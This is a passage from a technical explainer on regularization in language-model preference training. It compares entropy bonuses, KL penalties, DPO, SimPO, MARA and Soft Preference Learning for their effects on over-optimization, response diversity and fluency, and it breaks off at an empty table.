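A better test of cause and effect is to reverse the sign of the entropy term, so that it penalizes entropy instead of rewarding it. With this change, the 1B model trained without over-optimizing at the same learning rate where the entropy bonus had failed, and its results were competitive with KL-penalized training. Entropy therefore probably contributed to the failure, at least at that size. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found a related problem in control tasks, where maximizing entropy can cause training to fail when the task requires precise, low-entropy behaviour.

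Penalizing entropy did not work for the 2.8B model. Depending on the penalty's weight, either learning stalled or the policy over-optimized. The stalling makes sense because when entropy is very low, the summaries of a post are nearly identical and get nearly the same score, which leaves RLOO little to reinforce. The penalty may have protected the 1B model partly by slowing its learning, without giving it any information about which summaries were good.

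Another possible cause is that the algorithm takes steps that are too large. The RLOO implementation uses PPO's loss, which limits each update by clipping. Once the probability of a sampled response has changed by more than a set fraction, usually 20%, the loss gives no incentive to change it further in that direction. Çağatan and Akgün reduced this fraction to as little as 0.01% for the 2.8B model at the lowest learning rate, and the policy still over-optimized. Clipping has no effect on updates that stay within the limit, and many small updates in one direction can still add up to a large change.

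They also measured the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy. Under the entropy bonus, this divergence grew during training, even in runs that ended well and despite the low learning rates. Under the KL penalty, it stayed stable, even in the run where β was too small to prevent over-optimization. Since the algorithm was the same, the difference suggests that the objective matters, though they don't rule out an algorithmic cause as well.

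These results come from one task and small models, which Çağatan and Akgün chose partly because of limited computing power. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the KL penalty's advantage comes from the likelihood term and how much from summing over tokens instead of averaging. Training with an entropy bonus and a separately weighted likelihood term, both averaged over length, would test that more directly.

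### Entropy in the reward and the length of responses

Averaging the entropy bonus over tokens keeps it from rewarding length. At 1 nat per token and α = 0.05, a summed bonus would add 1 point of reward for every twenty extra tokens, whatever they contributed to the summary. The KL penalty doesn't reward length, because it is zero at any length when the policy is identical to the reference model, and otherwise each extra token increases it on average.

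Dividing by the response length |y| removes the reward for extra tokens, but it makes a single improbable token count more in a short response than in a long one. A token with a probability of one in ten million contributes 16.1 nats to the sum, which adds 1.6 nats to the average in a 10-token response and 0.16 in a 100-token response.

Averaging the entropy bonus over a response's tokens (length normalization) also reduces how much the reward has to favour natural text. With an ordinary bonus, natural responses of 100 tokens needed a reward advantage of 782α to make up half of the output, and longer ones needed more. With an averaged bonus, the weight on a 100-token response is α/100, so the advantage needed falls to about 7.8α and is the same at every length. The reward still has to supply that advantage.

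### Preference training without new samples

An entropy bonus has worked better when the policy learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The best-known such method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO starts from the reward expression in the earlier proof of the KL optimum, r = β log π − β log π0 + β log Z.

The usual loss for training a reward model depends only on the difference between the rewards of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Both have the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels:

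$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

A developer can minimize this loss on the policy directly, without a separate reward model and without generating any text during training.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, carried out the same derivation for the entropy bonus. Its optimal policy gives r = α log π + α log Z, so the loss becomes

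$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

and the reference model disappears. They compared the two losses on a version of Mistral 7B that had already learned to follow instructions. The training data were about 64,000 comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings. The score in the table is a percentage from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of about 800 instructions on which GPT-4 compares the model's responses with its own and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. Ranking accuracy is how often the model gives the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one.

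| Training | Score | Ranking accuracy | Average output length | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
| No reference model | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |
| Reference model without the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |

Training without a reference model improved the score, but by less than DPO, and its outputs were twice as long. It also had the best ranking accuracy, so fitting the comparisons more closely did not lead to better responses. The best weight α was very large. At α = 100, a difference of only 0.02 nats between the log-probabilities of two responses gives a predicted preference of 88%, so the loss requires little separation. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that training needed a large weight because higher entropy helps prevent degenerate output.

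They traced the length to the token that ends a response. DPO makes this token less probable too, and more so when β is small. Without a reference model, its probability became more extreme and differed less between preferred and rejected responses. This would be expected under an entropy bonus, because the optimal policy gives two equally good responses the same probability regardless of length. An ordinary language model gives a response of 300 tokens a far lower probability than one of 100. To bring these probabilities closer together, training has to make stopping less likely or the tokens of long responses more predictable.

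In the last row of the table, the reference is the starting model's probability for the response *without the prompt*, so it reflects how text is normally written but not which text answers the question. Adding this reference reduced the average length from 745 to 389, close to DPO's 359, but raised the score by less than a point. In this experiment, general knowledge of language was enough to control length, but DPO's reference, which also depends on the prompt, led to better answers.

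Results depend heavily on the reference model. With a more capable Mistral model as its reference, the same policy reached 20.25. Liu, Liu and Cohan also used that reference to train Tulu 2 7B, which never beat its starting score and produced degenerate output at every β of 0.1 or below. They suspect that a reference has to be similar enough to the policy. Tulu degenerated even with its own starting model as the reference when β was as small as 0.005.

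### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, got better results than DPO without a reference model. Their loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\alpha}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Unlike the loss without a reference model above, it uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum, and it has a target margin γ by which the preferred response should beat the rejected one. Meng and colleagues found that α between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5 generally worked well. Without the averaging, the model tended to write longer but worse responses. Raising the margin improved quality up to a point and then reduced it.

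| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on open chat data | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

These are again length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2. The Llama model's responses were about as long after SimPO as after DPO, so response length does not explain SimPO's higher score. The experiment in the first row is close to Liu, Liu and Cohan's, with the same base model and benchmark and similar training data. DPO scored about the same in both experiments, but the plain loss without a reference model scored below DPO in theirs, while SimPO scored 6.4 points above DPO in this one. The training details differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that much of SimPO's success comes from the two additions and not from the entropy objective.

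Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO from the entropy objective by replacing α with α/|y| after Z has cancelled, and then adding γ. The replacement isn't quite legitimate, because α log Z cancels only when both responses have the same weight, and now the weight depends on length. The derivation works better if it starts from the averaged bonus that they used with RLOO. The optimal policy then satisfies

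$$r(x,y)=\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)+1\big)+\lambda(x)$$

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it does cancel. What remains is SimPO's reward plus α/|y|. With α = 2.5 and responses of 200 and 300 tokens, this extra term differs by about 0.004 between the two, which is negligible next to the margin. SimPO without a margin is therefore very nearly the offline counterpart of the failed Pythia runs. But nothing in the entropy objective says that a developer should average over length or what the margin should be.

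### What replaces the reference model

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's policies stayed close to their starting models without a KL penalty. They attribute this to a small learning rate, a preference dataset that covers many kinds of task, and the ability of language models to learn from new data without forgetting old knowledge. A small learning rate probably doesn't fully explain it, since SimPO used a higher rate than DPO in one of its Llama 3 configurations, as Çağatan and Akgün point out.

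Çağatan and Akgün emphasize the fixed dataset and the margin. An online policy can generate text that the reward model overrates and then reinforce it, whereas an offline policy trains only on responses already in the dataset, most of which a competent model wrote. They also argue that the margin partly replaces the reference model. DPO's loss subtracts β log(π0(y_w)/π0(y_l)), which is constant for each pair, and SimPO subtracts γ instead. When they trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the log-ratio stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a constant might be a reasonable substitute. However, they plotted batch averages, which can be steady even if individual pairs vary widely. They acknowledge that a fixed margin treats easy and hard pairs alike.

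The margin also can't supply the information that separates natural text from gibberish. At SimPO's usual weights, the gap of 7.8α is about 16 to 20 points, and a dataset that only compares readable responses contains no evidence for such a gap. The fluency of SimPO's policies must come mainly from their starting weights, and training doesn't move the policies far enough to destroy it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the memory saved by dropping the reference model as an advantage of SimPO, but also warns that the policy is freer to drift or collapse.

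Çağatan and Akgün's own tests of SimPO fit this explanation. They trained Pythia 1B on the summarization data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is known to work for DPO. SimPO over-optimized at every margin, and more severely at larger ones, while the probabilities of the responses in the dataset fell sharply. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO worked well. Training on fixed data had not protected the policy from large updates. The online entropy runs with the same model had also failed at 10⁻⁶ and recovered at a lower learning rate.

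## How much diversity a KL penalty keeps

Early papers on preference training relied on the KL penalty to keep a policy varied as well as close to its reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof that the penalty prevents collapse. The optimal policy, π0·exp(r/β)/Z, gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce, so it never puts all its probability on one. The proof is correct, but it shows only that each of these probabilities is above zero. A response could have a probability of one in a trillion, and someone who samples a thousand responses will almost certainly never see it.

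### The odds between two responses

Odds give a better idea of how much diversity survives in practice. Dividing the optimal probability of one response by that of another cancels Z and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

When two correct proofs earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so if the reference model writes one 100 times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too at any β. With an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty, the optimal policy writes both equally often.

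Small differences in reward have large effects. Suppose the reference model gives two summaries the same probability, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 points higher. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring summary exp(0.1/0.01) = exp(10), or about 22,000, times as often as the other. An entropy bonus with α = 0.01 gives the same odds. When the reference probabilities are equal, either regularizer keeps variety only among responses whose rewards differ by no more than a few times its weight.

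A rare response can become as likely as a common one if its reward is higher by β times the logarithm of the reference odds. At odds of 100 to 1 and β = 0.01, the required difference is 0.046. Any larger difference makes the rare response more likely. β therefore controls both how diverse the policy's responses are and whether the policy favours common responses or high-scoring ones.

### The argument that the objective specifies collapse

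In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025; published at ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues used this formula to argue that a collapsed policy is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. If so, better algorithms and more computing power won't restore diversity.

The paper informally calls a policy diverse if every high-reward response has a high probability. Common settings fail this standard in two situations. When rewards vary and β is small, the policy concentrates on the top-scoring response. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, a reward difference of 0.1 between two responses multiplies the odds in favor of the better one by more than 10⁴³. When all correct answers earn the same reward, the policy keeps the reference model's odds among them, so lowering β does not make rare correct answers more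 likely relative to common ones.

"Collapse" seems too strong a word for the equal-reward case. A policy that keeps the reference model's odds among correct answers is as varied as the reference model with its mistakes filtered out.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with 100 possible tokens and two groups of good ones. One group earned a reward of 0.75 and was fairly probable under the reference model, while the other earned 1.0 and was less probable. Their log-probabilities differed by 1.9, so the preference should flip at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. In the simulation, it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

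Minimising KL(π‖target) and minimising KL(target‖π) give the same distribution when the divergence reaches zero, and a language model is flexible enough to represent many peaks. The direction of the divergence is still a common explanation for collapse, because textbooks describe the first as settling on one peak of the target and the second as covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast holds when the policy is too simple to match the target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to two peaks.

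Reversing the direction of the KL penalty, as GRPO's estimate does in effect, changes the optimal policy to β·π0/(λ − r), where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Like the usual penalty, this keeps the reference odds between responses with equal rewards. When rewards differ, it still favors the higher-reward responses, but much less strongly. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally probable under the reference model, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. The odds in favor of the better response are about 20 to 1 for β = 0.01 and 200 to 1 for β = 0.001, compared with 22,000 to 1 and more than 10⁴³ to 1 under the usual penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the direction less important than β and the rewards, which is right when rewards are tied but understates the difference when they vary.

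### Extra reward for rare good responses

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. A developer chooses a threshold for good responses. Among the sampled responses that reach it, the program picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model as an anchor, $z$. Each response $y$ that reaches the threshold then receives

$$r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_0(z)-\log\pi_0(y)\big)$$

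instead of its original reward. The extra amount cancels the disadvantage of a low reference probability, so all good responses are equally probable at the optimum. In the example of the two proofs, the rarer one gets an extra 0.046 at β = 0.01.

In the simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, in most cases 1, which the model had already produced more often before training. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still got the format right.

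This result supports the remedy more strongly than the theory. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them and cannot favour 2 over 1. The runs that settled on 2 must have collapsed for another reason, possibly because a small β makes the penalty too weak to correct chance imbalances in the sampled answers, which training then reinforces.

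A second experiment used creative requests, which have no right answer. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against one reward model, then drew ten responses to each of a set of new prompts and scored them with another reward model. In the table, word variety measures distinct short word sequences, semantic variety is the average distance between the responses' embeddings, and the last column is an estimate of how many of the ten responses were distinct in content.

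| Method | Training reward | Reward on new prompts | Word variety | Semantic variety | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

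MARA with the reversed penalty did best on new prompts and produced the most distinct responses. The gain for the usual penalty is less certain, because the standard errors in the last column are about 0.25. None of the trained models matched the starting model's semantic variety, though all of them used more varied wording.

The third experiment trained chemical language models, which write molecules as strings of characters, to propose molecules that bind to a target protein and that chemists could synthesize. With 10,000 evaluations of the reward, MARA found an average of 6,834 molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with 6,569 for the standard algorithm, REINVENT. Part of this advantage comes from the settings, since REINVENT found 6,746 with another setting. On a harder version of the task, with a threshold of 0.85, REINVENT's best setting found more molecules than MARA's. Broader measures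 of chemical diversity were about the same for both.

MARA also gives up some of the KL penalty's protection against gibberish. GX-Chen and colleagues note that, for responses above the threshold, the method is equivalent to replacing the response's reference probability with the anchor's. The likelihood term is then the same for all these responses, so only the entropy term affects how probability is distributed among them. In the million-string example, the optimal policy would spread its probability evenly over the 100,000 rewarded strings, and only one in 10,000 of its outputs would be fluent. The trained models presumably avoided this because they started out fluent and hardly ever sampled gibberish that could pass the threshold.

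*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising expected reward, a cause that a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it. If that probability is treated as a constant when computing updates, training leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With two possible outcomes, rewarded 1.0 and 0.9, the policy would produce them 53% and 47% of the time. The paper keeps the KL penalty as an option for staying close to a pretrained model, which remains important for text.

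### Measurements after preference training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) had measured the loss of diversity before these explanations appeared. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, they compared models based on LLaMA 7B before and after reward training. Some models summarized Reddit posts and others followed general instructions. For the summarization models, the researchers used PPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, which balanced performance and over-optimization well in their early tests.

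They drew 16 responses to each of 500 inputs and measured diversity in three ways. They counted distinct word sequences, correcting for length, and calculated distances between sentence embeddings. They also used a language model trained to recognise logical relations, and rated a set of responses as more diverse if its sentences contradicted each other more often and implied each other less often.

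Reward training substantially reduced the diversity of responses to the same input. On some measures it also made responses to *different* inputs more alike, though to a lesser extent. But the reward-trained models performed better than the supervised ones on both familiar and new kinds of input, such as news articles for a model trained on Reddit posts. Kirk and colleagues described this as a trade-off between generalisation and diversity.

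Such a loss is unsurprising given the odds formula. On a reward model's scale, a one-point difference means that about 73% of people would prefer the higher-scoring response. At β = 0.05, that difference multiplies the optimal odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by exp(20), or about 485 million. Training may stop well short of the optimum, but it pushes in that direction. Kirk and colleagues used only one value of β, so their experiment doesn't show how much diversity the KL penalty preserved.

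Supervised fine-tuning affects diversity too, not just reward training. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) distinguished the variety of next-token predictions from the variety of complete outputs, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward training affected the two differently.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) studied the diversity of concepts rather than wording. They had models simulate populations of people and compared the variation within each simulated person with the variation across the population. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes creating the simulated people either by raising the sampling temperature or by giving the model different personal backgrounds. Alignment training reduced diversity on this measure too, as the article's title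 indicates.

### Separate weights for entropy and likelihood

A KL penalty gives the same weight to its entropy term and its likelihood term, so a developer cannot ask for more variety without also tying the policy more closely to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues remove this constraint with a method called Soft Preference Learning, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_0(y)]$$

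The likelihood term can again count as part of the reward. That leaves an entropy bonus of weight α on the reward r + β log π0, so the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp(r(y)/\alpha)}{Z}$$

Setting α = β gives the KL penalty, and setting β = 0 gives the entropy bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same policy for an entropy bonus added to a KL penalty, so a penalty of 0.1 plus a bonus of 0.1 is equivalent to α = 0.2 and β = 0.1.

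The reference odds are now raised to the power β/α. When α/β = 2, the exponent is 1/2, so two equally rewarded responses with reference odds of 100 to 1 end up at 10 to 1.

Slocum and colleagues are also concerned with preferences that people don't share. Suppose that 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer another. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly gives the majority's choice an advantage of log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39 points. If the reference probabilities are equal, the optimal odds under a KL penalty are

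$$\exp\left(\frac{\log 4}{\beta}\right)=4^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.1 this ratio is 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The table compares this case with the case of the two equally rewarded responses at several weights.

| Weights | Equal rewards, reference odds of 100 to 1 | 80/20 preference, equal reference probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, α = β = 0.1 | 100 to 1 | 1,050,000 to 1 |
| α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 10 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
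| α = 1, β = 0.1 | 1.6 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| KL penalty, α = β = 1 | 100 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.1 | 1 to 1 | 1,050,000 to 1 |

An entropy bonus of the same weight amplifies the majority just as much as the KL penalty that Slocum and colleagues blame, and with no regularizer the minority's response would disappear completely. The KL penalty's narrower fault is that a single weight, β, controls both the entropy term and the likelihood term. Raising β to 1 would restore the 4 to 1 split, but it would also make the likelihood term count ten times as much relative to the reward. With separate weights, a developer can restore the split and keep the likelihood term small.

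A smaller likelihood term lowers the share of fluent strings. In the million-string example, that share falls from 99% under the KL penalty to 97% at α/β = 1.1 and 9% at α/β = 2. Under the reference model, a fluent string is about a million times as probable as a non-fluent one. At α/β = 2, taking the square root of the probabilities reduces this advantage to about a thousand, while non-fluent strings outnumber fluent ones by 10,000 to one.

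### Temperature over whole responses and per token

To get more varied text from a finished model, people usually raise the sampling temperature $t$. Sampling at temperature $t$ raises every next-token probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1. Soft Preference Learning does the same to the probabilities of whole responses. Its optimal policy is the KL optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled, so α/β is the temperature.

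Slocum and colleagues point out that applying a temperature to the distribution over whole responses never changes how those responses rank by probability. Applying a temperature to each token can change the ranking, because it rescales each token's distribution without accounting for the tokens that follow.

Suppose a response starts with a good token 99% of the time, and ten equally likely continuations can follow. The other 1% of the time, it starts with an odd token that allows only one continuation. Applying a temperature of 2 to each token raises the odd token's probability to 9%. Applying it to whole responses raises that probability to only 3%, because each of the ten good responses is only about ten times as likely as the odd one.

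However, if the odd token leads to a thousand equally probable garbled continuations, whole-response temperature gives it a probability of 50%, while per-token temperature still gives it 9%. Whole-response temperature preserves the ranking of individual responses, but the probabilities of a huge number of bad ones can still add up. This may be the more realistic case, since Cao and colleagues suspected that rare tokens derail the text that follows.

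A better reason for expecting less damage may be the way the temperature gets into the model. Slocum and colleagues trained on fixed comparisons with a version of the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

As with SimPO, the policy starts out fluent and trains only on a fixed set of mostly readable responses, so it can become more varied without getting close to the formula's optimum.

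A sampling temperature, on the other hand, acts on the entire vocabulary at every step. If one token has a probability of 98.5% and the other 152,063 have about 10⁻⁷ each, a temperature of 1.1 raises the total probability of those other tokens from 1.5% to about 6%, and a temperature of 1.5 raises it to 77%.

### Diversity, mathematics and calibration

To compare the two kinds of temperature, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with β = 0.1 on comparisons of chatbot responses. They sampled from an ordinary DPO model at per-token temperatures from 1 to 1.5, above which its output was almost all nonsense. For Soft Preference Learning, they trained separate models with α/β between 1 and 11.

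One test used 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The DPO model kept using the same name, gender and family relationship. Raising its temperature to 1.4 gave more variety but also many strings that weren't words. Soft Preference Learning with α/β = 2 gave a similar increase in variety with much less damage to the text, though the family relationships in one of its published stories are confused.

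They then plotted each of three measures of diversity against each of three measures of quality. The diversity measures were the distance between embeddings and a language model's ratings of how far responses disagreed and how far they differed in content. The quality measures were the win rate on Arena-Hard (a set of mostly technical requests), the score from a separate reward model, and the likelihood under the reference model. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with per-token temperature in all nine comparisons.

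Soft Preference Learning had a smaller advantage over better sampling methods. Top-k sampling draws only from a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and min-p sampling discards tokens that are much less probable than the top one. Soft Preference Learning did better than these two methods and top-p sampling on six of the nine curves. This fits the explanation that per-token temperature does harm mostly by sampling improbable tokens, since all three methods exclude them.

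Variety can help when someone samples many solutions and can recognise a correct one. Slocum and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH set. They used a different Mistral model, drew 128 solutions per problem and counted a problem as solved if any was correct. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. Hard problems are those that another Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve, and SPL stands for Soft Preference Learning.

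| GSM8K problems | Samples | DPO | DPO, t = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| Medium | 1 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| Easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |

On hard problems with 128 samples, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by about 10 percentage points and temperature-scaled DPO by about 4. It needed 84 samples to match DPO's result with 128. But it did worse on medium problems at every number of samples, and on easy ones DPO was far ahead with a single sample.

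The gain on hard problems also depends on a narrow choice of weights, since raising α/β from 1.1 to 1.2 turned it into a loss. Slocum and colleagues drew 200 problems from each dataset, and only some were hard, so 10 points is fewer than 20 problems. On hard MATH problems, however, α/β = 1.2 was the best setting, with 31.9% against 28.0% for DPO and 30.6% for temperature-scaled DPO. When all methods used min-p sampling, DPO did better on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did better on hard MATH problems.

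The pattern follows from the chance of solving a problem at least once in N attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Let p be the chance that a single attempt solves a problem. With 128 attempts, raising p from 0.1% to 0.5% on a hard problem raises the chance of at least one success from 12% to 47%. Lowering p from 30% to 20% on an easy problem makes no noticeable difference, because at least one attempt will almost certainly succeed. With only one attempt, the same changes lower the success rate by 10 points on the easy problem and raise it by 0.4 points on the hard one. Repetition also wastes attempts. At 128 samples, 30–40% of the solutions were ones the model had already produced.

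Slocum and colleagues also tested calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its chosen answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. On two multiple-choice tests, the DPO model was less well calibrated than the model before preference training. Raising α/β made calibration better than it was before preference training while accuracy stayed about the same, and values slightly above 1 raised accuracy a little. This is a weak argument for retraining because the answers are a single token long, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary temperature scaling corrects a loss of diversity well at that length.

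### Whether one best answer is enough

Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1 (α = 1 reproduces an 80/20 split). Even with separate weights, the extra entropy from a high α lowered the quality of the responses, though they never became mostly nonsense. When the researchers asked for opinions on political statements at α/β = 2, one response was readable but supported its claim with what looks like an invented quotation from Frantz Fanon.

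They suggest that noise in the data may explain part of this decline. In the chatbot comparisons they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of that disagreement is random. Suppose everyone would agree on the better of two answers after careful thought, but raters carelessly pick the worse one a fifth of the time. The resulting 80/20 split doesn't reflect a real difference of opinion. A policy that matches it, with odds of 4 to 1, gives the worse answer a fifth of the time. A policy with odds of a million to one nearly always gives the better answer, so its low entropy removes the rating errors, as a majority vote would.

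If a fifth of people really do have different tastes, the same policy almost never gives them what they prefer. Comparisons that record only which response each rater chose don't show whether tastes really differ, so the training data may not contain the information needed to choose the right value of α.

For many requests, the readers who objected to Korbak and colleagues' argument seem right that low entropy is not a fault. Someone who asks for a bug fix or a translation usually wants the best one available, and DPO's single-sample results on GSM8K show that extra variety can reduce accuracy. Even questions of opinion don't always call for variety between responses. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on reducing income inequality in which 55% favour a higher minimum wage and the rest divide among three other policies. They would like a model's answers to reflect that range. But a person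 who asks once gets one answer, and a response that explains all four positions would be more informative than one that gives a single position chosen at random.

Diversity between responses matters more when someone will compare many of them, as with story ideas, candidate drugs or difficult problems that have a checker. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical methods and 40% use coordinates. At β = 0.1 and with equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy would use coordinates in about one attempt in 59. If only coordinates work, most users who ask once would get a failed attempt, but someone who samples 128 attempts would probably see about two that use coordinates. At α = 0.2, they would see about 15.

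## Why models trained without a reference penalty can stay fluent

The best evidence against the need for a KL penalty comes from models trained on checkable answers. The AI company Mistral trained Magistral Medium by reinforcement learning alone, with no KL penalty. *Magistral* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, rose from 26.8% to 73.6%, and the sample solutions in the paper are in ordinary, rather chatty English. But when Ziegler and colleagues had earlier trained GPT-2 without a penalty, it wrote gibberish.

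### Developers who dropped the penalty

Mistral followed a training recipe from *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *DAPO* argues that preference training aims to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, but a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far anyway, so the KL penalty is unnecessary. Mistral gave much the same reason for omitting the penalty and added that keeping a copy of the reference model in memory wasn't worth the compute.

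On long responses, a KL penalty can outweigh the reward even when the policy stays close to the reference model. If the two differ by only 0.05 nats per token, the divergence over 10,000 tokens is 500 nats. At β = 0.05, the value that Kirk and colleagues used for summaries, the penalty would be 25 points, against a reward of at most 1, though the text might be hardly less natural than before. This may be why Mistral found that a KL penalty mostly hindered training.

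The argument explains why a penalty hinders training, but not why the text stays readable without one. The published results don't isolate the effect of removing it either. DAPO raised the AIME accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 30% with plain GRPO to 50% and added its techniques one at a time to measure what each contributed, but removing the KL penalty wasn't one of the steps.

Mistral also tried an entropy bonus on a model with 3 billion parameters. On mathematics problems alone, entropy fell despite the bonus. On a mixture of mathematics and programming problems, with the same coefficient, entropy rose far too high. Mistral doesn't explain why. The reward may have opposed the bonus less strongly on the mixture, since the balance between them depends on the data as well as the coefficient.

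Changing PPO's clipping worked better. With the usual limit of 20%, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to at most 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can reach 1. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. A rare token that keeps earning rewards then needs at least 16 updates to go from 0.01 to 0.5, instead of 22. Mistral adjusted the upper limit between 26% and 28% during training to keep entropy steady. In the 3-billion-parameter runs, a higher limit maintained entropy on mathematics, but entropy fell on the mixture.

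An entropy bonus raises the probability of the whole tail at every step, but the wider limit lets the reward raise a rare token's probability further only after the policy has sampled that token in a successful response. This rarely happens with nonsense tokens.

DAPO did find that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. GRPO averages the loss over each response's tokens, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response, and training barely discouraged these patterns. Entropy and length kept rising. Giving every token the same weight made the growth in length healthier, although it added only one point of accuracy. The reward contained enough information to discourage the gibberish, but averaging the loss within each response had weakened its effect.

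### A small penalty with a moving reference

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) kept the penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In their view, the case for removing the penalty often applies to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Training without the penalty could do more damage to a model that already writes coherent reasoning.

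Their coefficient was only 0.0001. In the example above, a divergence of 500 nats would subtract 0.05 points, so the policy could still move far from the reference model to get a correct answer. But the penalty's share of the loss grew during training, and updates became smaller. The team therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated, describes this technique under the name ProRL and reports that with a fixed reference, the accumulated divergence stalls training after a few hundred steps.

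The NVIDIA team compared four ways of training:

| Method | Effect on entropy | The team's assessment |
|---|---|---|
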